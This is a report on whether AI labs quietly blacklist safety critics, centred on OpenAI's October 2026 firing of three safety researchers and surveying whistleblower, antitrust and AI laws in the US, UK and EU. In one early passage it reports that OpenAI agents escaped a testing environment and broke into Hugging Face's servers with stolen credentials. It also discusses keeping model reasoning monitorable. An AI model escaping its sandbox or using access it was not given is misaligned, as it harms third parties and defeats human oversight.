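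Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI safety and governance, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He refused to sign the company's exit papers. The New York Times put his shares at roughly $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After Piper's article, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision embarrassed him. OpenAI dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo kept his shares. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises and said it would not enforce them.

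The agreements could have kept a refusal to hire from becoming public, though they didn't stop rivals from hiring anyone. If a former OpenAI employee believed that Google DeepMind had rejected her because of her objections to OpenAI, she could hardly have said so publicly without repeating those objections and risking her shares. Most former employees have been free of that threat since May 2024, and two and a half years later there is still no first-hand report of such a refusal. This is some evidence that labs rarely tell critics openly that they are unwelcome, but much weaker evidence that quiet refusals are rare, since critics might not recognize them.

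### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let researchers from the outside groups METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the break-in.

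Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during that investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on it and was trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models *monitorable*, meaning that people can check a model's reasoning by reading what it writes while it works on a problem. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's program of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a petition for pacing that summer.

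OpenAI dismissed all three, as the Wall Street Journal first reported on October 1. The company said they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken its trust, but it has not published the details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face break-in.

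The three describe their exit conversations differently. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing or giving examples, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He replied on social media that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. The stated reason for Wang's exit was that she had opened an executive's email.

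They answered these points and some rumors in a letter they posted on October 8. Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own, so she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes. Korbak says he tried to follow the rules, which OpenAI was still writing because nobody had run such an investigation before. Balesni says he worked with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

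All three deny giving The Information the material for a September article that said OpenAI's new Astra model might be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get labs to agree on limits. They also ask OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, to set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors.

For *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. That wording suggests their work with the evaluator was at least part of the problem,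 which fits Korbak's account better than it fits the statement OpenAI gave to Forlini.

More specific allegations came later in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, were set to delete messages automatically. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

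The deleted messages could have contained model designs or proof that no one shared any. Redwood had OpenAI's permission to see some internal records, so an employee could plausibly have been unsure what he was allowed to discuss with a researcher there. But Wang's explanation covers only one email, and OpenAI says each of them broke the rules repeatedly. Outsiders, including rival labs thinking of hiring one of them, can't tell who is right.

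In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) see a contradiction in OpenAI's conduct. Altman had called it a great idea to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and less than three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. The timing looks bad, but a company can agree to open its records to an evaluator and still object if an employee decides alone what to send. Whether OpenAI contradicted itself therefore depends on what the three employees shared.

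### The response in Congress

Critics of OpenAI treated the case as retaliation from the first day. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who complained that Altman was calling for slower development while allegedly firing the people hired to keep the public safe.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply.

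As Constantin describes them, these requests all concern OpenAI's own conduct. Even a complete answer might provide no evidence about whether another lab has turned down any of the three. It could still help the three find work, because a precise account of what they shared would let other employers judge for themselves.

### Where the three work now

As of early December 2026, there is no public report that Korbak, Wang or Balesni has taken a new job. None of them has said that they applied to another lab or that one refused to hire them.

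Nine weeks is too short to conclude much from this. Google DeepMind's hiring process alone takes four to ten weeks. The False Claims Act whistleblowers in the earlier study waited 1.1 years on average for their next job. If the three faced the same average wait and job offers arrived at a steady rate, each would have an 85% chance of still being jobless after nine weeks, and there would be a 61% chance that all three were. Frontier researchers probably find jobs faster than that. With an average wait of three months, the chance that all three are still looking would fall to about 12%. Even that figure assumes they started looking immediately and would have announced any offer they accepted.

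Each of them has a former employer that might want them back. Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. People there can compare OpenAI's accusation with their own experience of working with them, as OpenAI could when it hired Barret Zoph. Anthropic had also expanded outside evaluators' access before OpenAI promised to, so it might regard Korbak's experience with METR as a qualification.

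Jobs outside the labs may depend on the labs more than they seem to. An independent group that tests OpenAI's unreleased models needs OpenAI to grant it access. Its director might hesitate to hire someone OpenAI says it can't trust with sensitive information, even if OpenAI never mentions the hire to the group. There is no sign that any group has turned one of the three down for this reason. But a safety researcher who might leave a lab for an evaluation group can't assume that the lab will have no influence there.

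Rumors could also follow them. Wang wrote that people inside OpenAI were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three, and Korbak and colleagues mention an allegation, never put to them, about a memo to the board. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July. If only 2% of them moved to other labs over the next year, that would be about 90 people, some of whom would have heard the rumors but not the answers. This could do damage even if nobody intended a blacklist.

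### Where earlier critics went

The table lists these three along with 14 other people who clashed with or criticized a lab. "Known to have sought lab work" refers to jobs at frontier labs after the person left.

| Critic | Dispute | How they left | Next post | At a frontier lab? | Known to have sought lab work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Resisted Google's demand to withdraw a paper on the risks of language models | Left Google, December 2020; she says it fired her, Google said she resigned | Founded the research institute DAIR | No | No |
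| Margaret Mitchell | Defended Gebru and gathered evidence about her treatment | Google fired her in February 2021, saying she moved confidential files | Hugging Face | No | No |
| Jacob Hilton | Signed *A Right to Warn* after leaving | Left OpenAI, 2023 | Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit | No | No |
| William Saunders | Signed *A Right to Warn*, testified to the Senate | Resigned from OpenAI, February 2024 | Public advocacy; later post unclear | Unclear | No |
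| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Warned OpenAI's board about weak security | OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak | Founded an investment fund | No | No |
| Pavel Izmailov | No known public criticism | OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Refused to sign the exit agreement | Resigned from OpenAI, April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | No | No |
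| Jan Leike | Said OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Resigned from OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Todor Markov | Attacked Altman's integrity in a 2025 court filing | Left OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Miles Brundage | Said no lab was ready for human-level AI | Resigned from OpenAI, October 2024 | Founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits | No | No |
| Steven Adler | Said the pace of development terrified him | Left OpenAI, late 2024 | Independent writer | No | No |
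| Zoë Hitzig | Objected to advertising in ChatGPT | Resigned from OpenAI, February 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Mrinank Sharma | Warned of pressure to set values aside | Resigned from Anthropic, February 2026 | Said he hoped to study poetry | None known | No |
| Jacob Coxon | Publicly attacked Anthropic's safety practices | Resigned from Anthropic, September 2026 | None reported | None known | No |
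| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Disputed their dismissals and defended work with outside evaluators | OpenAI fired them, October 2026 | None reported | None known | No |

Three of the 17 people joined another frontier lab. The last column may make the labs look more welcoming than they are, because the only people we know sought lab jobs are the three who got them. If a lab had turned down Adler or Saunders, the table would not show it.

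Of the three, only Leike was clearly hired by a lab just after publicly criticizing its rival. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI and announced his move to Anthropic less than two weeks later. The talks may have started before he wrote that, but Anthropic still hired him after reading it. Markov was already working at Anthropic when he attacked Altman's integrity in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic may not have known his views when it hired him, and if it did, it had little reason to reject him for being critical of a competitor.

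Izmailov's case concerns an accusation of leaking rather than a criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays The Information's report that OpenAI dismissed him and Aschenbrenner together, after the power struggle over Altman's leadership. Anthropic still hired Izmailov, so the accusation didn't shut him out of frontier work, although he had also worked on reasoning, a skill that every lab wanted in 2024.

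All three went to Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI after disagreements. Other OpenAI staff have since followed Leike there. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* notes that Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, left to work under him. A manager who quit a lab over safety is unlikely to hold it against an applicant who did the same.

This helps critics of OpenAI most. Someone who falls out with Anthropic loses the one lab that has clearly hired OpenAI's critics, and there is no comparable record of OpenAI or Google DeepMind hiring Anthropic's. Only Sharma and Coxon could have tested so far whether those labs would hire an Anthropic critic, and there is no sign that either tried.

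### The missing number of applicants

The table can't show whether labs refuse critics, because we don't know how many of these people applied. A simpler example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that two of ten critics join another lab, and that a critic who applies has a 60% chance of getting a lab job without blacklisting and a 20% chance with it.

If all ten applied, the chance of exactly two being hired would be about 30% with blacklisting and 1% without it, so two hires would favor blacklisting by about 28 to 1. If only four applied, the chance would be about 15% with blacklisting and 35% without it, so the same two hires would favor no blacklisting by a little over 2 to 1.

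Each hire divides the odds of blacklisting by three, since a hire is a third as likely with it (20% against 60%). Each rejection doubles the odds, since a rejection is twice as likely with it (80% against 40%). After *h* hires and *r* rejections, the odds of blacklisting have therefore changed by a factor of

2ʳ / 3ʰ.

With two hires, three rejections give a ratio of 8/9, which very slightly favors no blacklisting. A fourth rejection raises it to 16/9, which favors blacklisting, so a single unreported rejection can reverse the conclusion.

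The same formula gives a range for the real critics. Of the 13 who left before September 2026, three joined labs and ten are not known to have done so. If none of those ten applied, the factor is 1/27, which is strong evidence against blacklisting. If all ten applied and failed, it is 1,024/27, or about 38 to 1 in favor of blacklisting. Five quiet rejections would barely change the odds. Asking the ten whether they had applied to a lab could narrow this range considerably, but nobody seems to have published their answers.

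Even with those answers, the calculation would have two weaknesses. Like the earlier calculation about three silences, it can't distinguish blacklisting from independent avoidance. It would also miss any critics who don't apply because they expect every lab to refuse them. If fear of blacklisting deterred most applicants, there would be few rejections to count, and the result would show little sign of blacklisting.

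### Why critics might not be at labs

Many of these people seem to have wanted to leave the industry. Sharma wrote of studying poetry when he resigned from Anthropic. Brundage said he wanted to be more independent and publish more freely, and Gebru set up her institute to do research outside the big technology companies. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Someone who thinks all the labs are in a dangerous race has little reason to move to another one. The people with the most sweeping criticisms are therefore probably the least likely to apply, but labs would also have the most reason to refuse them, so their absence from the labs is especially hard to interpret.

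This explanation doesn't fit everyone. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI's mission was central to their lives and that they are proud of their work there. They complain about how OpenAI treated its safety staff, but nothing in their complaint suggests that they object to working at a lab. If they still don't have lab jobs in a year, a change of heart about the industry will be a less convincing explanation than it is for Sharma.

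A legal dispute can delay a hire even when the lab and the candidate both want it. If the candidate has been accused of leaking model designs, the lab may worry that her old employer will accuse it of receiving them. The lab's lawyers and her own might advise waiting until the old employer either sues or loses interest. The delay would look like blacklisting from outside, but it should end when the dispute does.

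Labs also have an interest in keeping secrets. Free Press Journal reports that the October dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. After such an arrest, a company may treat automatically deleted messages as a serious warning sign even if it doesn't object to the sender's views on safety, and other labs may do the same.

Aschenbrenner's case shows how hard it can be to distinguish a leak from ordinary research. He said in a 2024 interview that the supposed leak was a document of safety ideas that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He also said that OpenAI had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about the company's weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Balesni gave a very similar account two years later, including the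 removal of sensitive details. Either OpenAI's safety researchers keep misjudging what they may share, or the company keeps applying its rules strictly to people it has other reasons to dislike, or both.

An accusation of leaking doesn't alone explain where people went next. OpenAI accused Izmailov and Aschenbrenner at the same time, and Izmailov joined Anthropic while Aschenbrenner went into finance. The labs may be less forgiving now, though. In 2024 a lab might have lost its lead in one product if someone stole a design, whereas Anthropic is now a listed company with investors to reassure.

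Fame probably protects some critics. Curi reports that the best researchers are so scarce that some pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and that labs let these researchers criticize company strategy online. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep such people. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized.

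Speaking out in a large group can also protect people. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the pacing petition made up almost 9% of the company's staff in July. A rival that refused to consider any of them would exclude a large part of the talent it most wants. But several lab executives also supported what the petition asked for, so signing it was much safer than accusing one's own managers of ignoring a danger.

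The table leaves out the least protected critics because it includes only people journalists wrote about. According to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. The letter, as Constantin reports it, doesn't name the employees, so if either has since left and applied to another lab, outsiders wouldn't know to ask what happened.

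## What the law forbids and what a rejected critic can prove

A critic who thinks she was refused a job because of her complaint might have a claim against the lab she left, the lab that refused her, or several labs that acted together. The law is strictest about lies by a former employer and much weaker against a company that never employed her and declined to hire her.

### What a former employer may say

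In California, an employer commits a crime if it uses a misrepresentation to keep a former employee from getting a job, or tries to. Under sections 1050 to 1054 of the state's Labor Code (reproduced in Justia's *Chapter 4. Reemployment Privileges*, 2010), the former employee can also sue for three times her losses. Suppose a manager falsely tells another lab that a former researcher leaked documents, and she ends up in a job that pays $300,000 a year instead of $1 million. She would lose $700,000 in one year, which would entitle her to $2.1 million. Her old employer is also liable if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the lie.

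An employer may truthfully explain why someone left if asked. Volunteering the explanation is *prima facie* evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove the violation unless the employer rebuts it. The current text in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1053* keeps this rule. A manager who calls a friend at a rival to warn him about a critic therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one who waits to be asked.

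Much of what could hurt a critic falls outside these sections. "She went to the press" may be true, and "she is difficult" is an opinion that is hard to prove false. The sections also apply only to the former employer and people acting for it, which excludes investors and former colleagues who now work at the new lab.

Referees also have a *qualified privilege*, a defense that protects an honest reference even if it turns out to be wrong. Section 47 of California's Civil Code gives it to an employer that answers a prospective employer's question without malice and on credible evidence. The law firm California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer says the defense also applies to claims under section 1050, and that those claims must be filed within one year of discovering the misrepresentation. Counting from discovery matters because people can learn of a warning long after it was given, as Mira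 Sorvino did after about 19 years.

The privilege doesn't cover remarks about speech or activities that the law protects. A manager who tells a rival that an employee reported their company to the attorney general therefore loses this defense. But if the remark is true, the employee still can't sue for misrepresentation or defamation, and would have to argue that the reference itself was retaliation.

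The US Supreme Court unanimously held in *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997) that a discrimination law protecting "employees" from retaliation also covered former employees. Shell had fired Charles Robinson, who filed a charge of race discrimination and then applied for a job elsewhere. He said Shell gave him a bad reference because of the charge. Shell argued that he was no longer an employee, but the Court rejected that reading, partly because it would let companies deter complaints by retaliating after a dismissal. The ruling concerns a law against discrimination, so it doesn't directly help someone who complained about safety tests. In Britain, the Court of Appeal reached a similar result for whistleblowers in *Woodward v. Abbey National* (2006).

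### When a new employer refuses her

Many American laws against retaliation protect only a company's own employees, not applicants it rejects. Natalie Dellinger was suing her former employer over unpaid wages when SAIC, a defense contractor, offered her a job that depended on a security clearance. She listed the lawsuit on the clearance form, and SAIC withdrew the offer. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, that she couldn't sue SAIC even if it had withdrawn the offer because of the wage lawsuit.

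Other laws do cover applicants. The discrimination statute in Robinson's case names them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report securities fraud and some related crimes. The Labor Department's regulations under the act cover anyone applying to a listed company and forbid blacklisting. Anthropic's stock market listing brought it under that law. But a safety researcher would have to connect the danger she reported to something illegal or misleading to investors, as Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*.

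California protects applicants through two sections of its Labor Code. Section 1102.5, as reproduced on FindLaw, covers an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be lawbreaking to a government agency or to someone at work with authority over her or the problem. It also forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for having done this "in any former employment". This wording applies more clearly to someone a new lab hires and then punishes than to someone it rejects. However, section 98.6, also on FindLaw, entitles an applicant to the job and her lost wages if an employer refused to hire her because of conduct protected in the same chapter as section 1102.5.

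Together, these sections should stop a lab from rejecting a candidate because she reported a rival's lawbreaking. No court appears to have applied them to an AI lab. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect a report to a newspaper, though, and a contractor may have no protection. Borkenheim's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* reports that the state's Supreme Court has confirmed that the Labor Code's whistleblower protections cover only employees. A critic who campaigned for AI legislation might have a separate argument, because the same chapter forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities.

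British law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody broke the law. Their rights against a new employer depend on whether it has already taken them on. The claimant in *BP Plc v. Elstone & Anor* (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2010) had worked for Petrotechnics, which evaluated safety for clients including BP. He said that he told two senior BP employees about safety concerns, and that Petrotechnics dismissed him for revealing confidential information. Three days later he started consulting for BP. While he was discussing further work, a BP manager told him that BP would no longer engage him, because Petrotechnics had told the manager about the dismissal.

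BP argued that the law protected the whistleblower only from retaliation by the employer he had when he spoke up. The judge disagreed, holding that the whistleblower needed only to have been somebody's worker when he made the disclosure and BP's worker when BP harmed him. But the judge accepted that someone who was merely applying to BP would have had no claim.

BP's lawyer warned that this reading might make employers reluctant to hire anyone who looked like a whistleblower. The judge thought the worry was unrealistic, because a company with no connection to a disclosure would hardly want to punish anyone for it. That seems too optimistic about AI labs, since a lab that doesn't care what a critic revealed about a rival may still fear what she would reveal if it hired her.

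In 2025 the Court of Appeal confirmed that most job applicants have no whistleblowing protection. BDBF's *Court of Appeal confirms that whistleblowing protection for job applicants remains very* describes the case of a woman who applied unsuccessfully for council jobs. She then alleged that she had been verbally assaulted in an interview and that an interviewer had submitted fraudulent accounts to a charitable trust. The council found her complaint unsubstantiated and denied her a review. She claimed that this was retaliation, and that excluding applicants from whistleblowing law breached her human rights.

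The Court of Appeal held that job applicants are not in a comparable position to workers or to applicants for National Health Service jobs, both of whom the law protects, according to Employment Cases Update's *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council [2025] EWCA Civ 379* (2025). Sullivan's complaint concerned her interviews, not an earlier job. But Protect, a whistleblowing charity that intervened in the case, says that applicants outside the health service also have no remedy if a new employer rejects them for having raised concerns in the past. A researcher who leaves Google DeepMind in London after reporting a danger would therefore have no whistleblowing claim against a second London lab that refused to hire her because of the report.

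### When employers act together

If labs agreed not to hire a critic, she could sue under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The federal antitrust agencies warned in their January 2025 guidelines that agreements between companies not to hire can bring criminal charges, although the guidelines don't bind the courts.

Blacklisted people have sued under this law before. Bill Radovich, an American football player, left the Detroit Lions in 1946 for a team in a rival league. He alleged that when a minor-league club later offered him a job, the National Football League told the club he was blacklisted and warned it of severe penalties if it signed him. In 1957 the Supreme Court allowed his claim to proceed. A successful claimant can collect three times her losses, plus legal fees.

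Radovich could point to a threat, but a researcher who knows only that several labs rejected her would probably have her claim dismissed before she could demand the emails that might prove it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough to begin an antitrust case without facts that suggest an agreement. The rejections alone don't suggest one, because each lab could equally have decided on its own to avoid her. The employees in the Silicon Valley no-poach case had an easier start, since the Justice Department had already investigated.

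A private reference isn't an agreement. If a manager gives a rival company a harsh opinion and leaves the hiring decision to it, the two have shared information without promising each other anything. Antitrust law therefore misses much informal blacklisting. A written promise, such as the one DeepSeek reportedly required from its investors, would at least be easier to prove.

Britain's 2010 blacklisting regulations, which followed the construction scandal, protect job applicants better than its whistleblowing law does. A rejected applicant can bring a claim against the company, and once she shows facts suggesting that it relied on a prohibited list, the company must prove otherwise. But the list has to concern union members or union activities. The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers extend the ban to lists compiled for another purpose that an employer then used to discriminate, but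 those lists must still concern union members or activities.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive comes closest to describing what AI insiders fear. Article 19 forbids blacklisting through a "sector or industry-wide informal or formal agreement" that may keep someone from finding work in the industry. It also forbids negative references given in retaliation. The article may still cover labs that each avoid a critic separately, even though the word "agreement" seems to exclude them, because its listed examples are part of a wider ban on retaliation "in any form". Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so whether those labs are covered could differ between countries.

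### What the AI laws add

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some reports of danger even when no law has been broken. It forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a *covered employee*, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must involve a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

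LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition of a covered employee could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. Employees outside the definition are protected only for reporting lawbreaking, including violations of SB 53.

To be protected, a covered employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority over her or the problem, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR would probably not qualify by themselves.

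SB 53 doesn't reach hiring by a different company, because its ban applies only to the developer whose activities the employee reported. Section 98.6 doesn't cover this either, because it refers to Chapter 5 of that part of the Labor Code, and SB 53's protections are in Chapter 5.1. A rival lab can't legally reject a researcher for reporting that her lab published a false statement about a danger, because she is reporting lawbreaking. But it apparently can reject her for reporting the danger itself if her lab has broken no law.

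Congress has not passed the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill was still awaiting action in July, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analyzed it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and there is no sign that it has advanced since. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial danger. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that it would not protect disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups.

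The bill bars employers from "blacklisting" such a person, but it defines an employer as someone who pays "a covered individual" for work. If that phrase means the blacklisted person herself, a lab that never hired her can't break the rule. A lawyer could answer that every lab pays somebody who fits the description, and that companies other than her own employer are the ones that act on a blacklist. Courts would have to decide which reading is right.

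The bill's remedies also assume that she had the job, since they include reinstatement and double back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court excluded equity from back pay, doubling the rest would give her only about what she would have earned anyway.

Starting in August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to people who report violations of the Act. The article adds no hiring rules, so its effect on a second lab where such a person seeks a job depends on the directive and national law.

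| Law | What the person reports | Does it reach a lab that never employed her? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, sections 1102.5 and 98.6 | Suspected lawbreaking | Yes |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Federal violations, security weaknesses, neglected dangers | Unclear |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Securities fraud and some related crimes | Yes, if the lab is a listed company |
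| British whistleblowing law | Lawbreaking, danger to health or safety | No |
| EU directive with Article 87 | Violations of the AI Act | Possibly, depending on national law |

### A claim in California

Suppose a researcher tells her manager that their lab is not following its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. She leaves four months later, and a second lab in San Francisco rejects her. She can sue or file a complaint with the state's Labor Commissioner. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* lists a one-year deadline for the complaint.

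She must show that the law protected her report, that the second lab knew about it, and that the lab rejected her because of it. The lab's knowledge may be the hardest to prove, since she complained in private and somebody would have had to pass the complaint on.

An employee who sues under section 1102.5 need only show that her report probably contributed to the employer's action against her. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it had legitimate reasons to take the same action anyway. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) contrasts this with an older test, under which the employer offers a legitimate reason and the worker must prove it is a pretext. An applicant who relies on section 98.6 may face the older test, because the legislature wrote the easier one for claims under section 1102.5.

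Section 98.6 also presumes retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a protected report. That presumption won't help her against the second lab, because it refers to "the employee's claim" and she was only an applicant there. The lab also rejected her more than four months after she spoke up.

A rejected critic can't win a civil case on unexplained rejections alone. The court must find her claim more than 50% likely to be true, and the three rejections in the earlier example left the probability well below that, so she needs evidence from inside the lab.

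A privacy request is the cheapest way to look for evidence of blacklisting. CalChamber's *Applications for Employment* explains that California's privacy law gives employers duties over applicants' personal information. A company normally has 45 days to answer a request, but its answer won't reveal a call that left no record.

If her lawsuit survives the lab's first attempt to have it dismissed, she can use *discovery* to demand emails and chat messages, and her lawyer can question the hiring manager under oath about whom he called and what they told him. He may lie or have forgotten, but few other procedures can force a private reference into the open. However, every other lab can now read that she sued an employer for turning her down.

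If she agreed to an arbitration clause when she applied, a private arbitrator would decide the case, usually with less discovery and without a public hearing. California passed a law against making people accept such clauses to get a job, but a court order stops the Labor Commissioner from enforcing it against agreements that the Federal Arbitration Act covers. If the second lab never had her sign anything, she can probably take it to court. If she claims that the first lab gave a false reference, her agreement with that lab could still require arbitration.

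### The same claim in the EU

Now suppose she works in Munich and tells the authorities in September 2026 that her lab has violated the AI Act. A second Munich lab rejects her. Under Article 21 of the directive, she has to show that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume retaliation, and whoever took the measure against her must prove it had good grounds.

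This spares her the hardest part of the California claim. The directive's wording doesn't limit the duty to her old employer, but a German court could still decide that an ordinary rejection by a company she never worked for doesn't count as a detriment under the law. There appears to be no leading ruling on this. The lab could also win by proving that it knew nothing about her report.

Her position would be worse if she had gone straight to a newspaper. The directive protects public disclosures only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

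EU data protection law entitles her to a copy of the personal data the lab holds on her, normally within a month, including anything it has recorded about the source. The lab may withhold some details to protect a referee. German courts give her much less access to an opponent's documents than she would get through discovery in California, but the presumption partly makes up for this. The directive also prevents an arbitration agreement from waiving or limiting her rights.

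A rejected critic who wins under Germany's whistleblower law gets compensation but no right to be hired. California's section 98.6 entitles her to the job, but the lab may have finished the project she applied to join by the time a court orders it to hire her.

### Penalties, records and test calls

California's civil penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is too small to deter a lab. LawAI points out that it is at most $10,000, while other violations of SB 53 can bring penalties of up to $1 million. A researcher paid $1 million a year earns $10,000 in about four days. A whistleblower can recover far more in damages, but only if she can prove her case.

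Slow procedures add to the problem. The federal bill borrows its complaint process from aviation law, and Wilson and colleagues describe a Boeing whistleblower's case that the government took nearly four years to investigate. The bill would let a whistleblower go to court after 180 days without a final decision, but even that is a long time in a field where a lab can double its research staff in a year.

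A reversed burden of proof, as in the EU, would help applicants who can't see inside a lab, but it would also make honest labs lose some cases. Suppose 100 rejected critics sue, and labs refused 20 of them for speaking up. If the labs can document a good reason for 80% of the 80 honest rejections and invent a convincing one for half of the 20 retaliatory ones, courts will rule against them 26 times, and 16 of those rulings will be wrong.

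Better hiring records would improve those results. If labs could document 95% of their honest rejections, courts would find against them 14 times, and only four of those findings would be wrong. A lab could record why it rejected each finalist, whose opinions its staff sought, and whether anyone mentioned a complaint. A manager could still leave a call out of the record, but that would break a company rule, and a colleague who knew about the call could report it.

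Some applicants pay a firm to pose as a recruiter and call their old employer to find out what it says about them. The call can reveal a false statement from a human resources department, and the prospect of triple damages in California may justify the fee. But it won't reveal an opinion that a manager shares only with people he knows. California forbids secretly recording a confidential call, so the caller would have to testify from memory or notes.

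Employers have a good argument against making references legally riskier to give. A lab about to trust someone with unreleased models needs to know whether she stole files from her last employer or harassed a junior colleague. More legal risk would also lead people to share even more of their candid opinions in private calls.

An employer can also be sued over what a reference leaves out. Seyfarth describes a California school district that praised a former employee's work with children without mentioning his misconduct with them. He molested a child at his next job, and the child was able to sue the district for misrepresentation.

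One compromise would keep references mostly candid but give the candidate a chance to answer them. When an American employer pays an outside company for a background check, the Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires the employer to show the candidate the report before rejecting her because of it. The law doesn't cover calls that a hiring manager makes himself. If it did, a critic falsely accused of leaking documents could correct the claim while the job was still open. References would also become somewhat less candid, because a candidate who has had only two managers can easily guess which of them complained.
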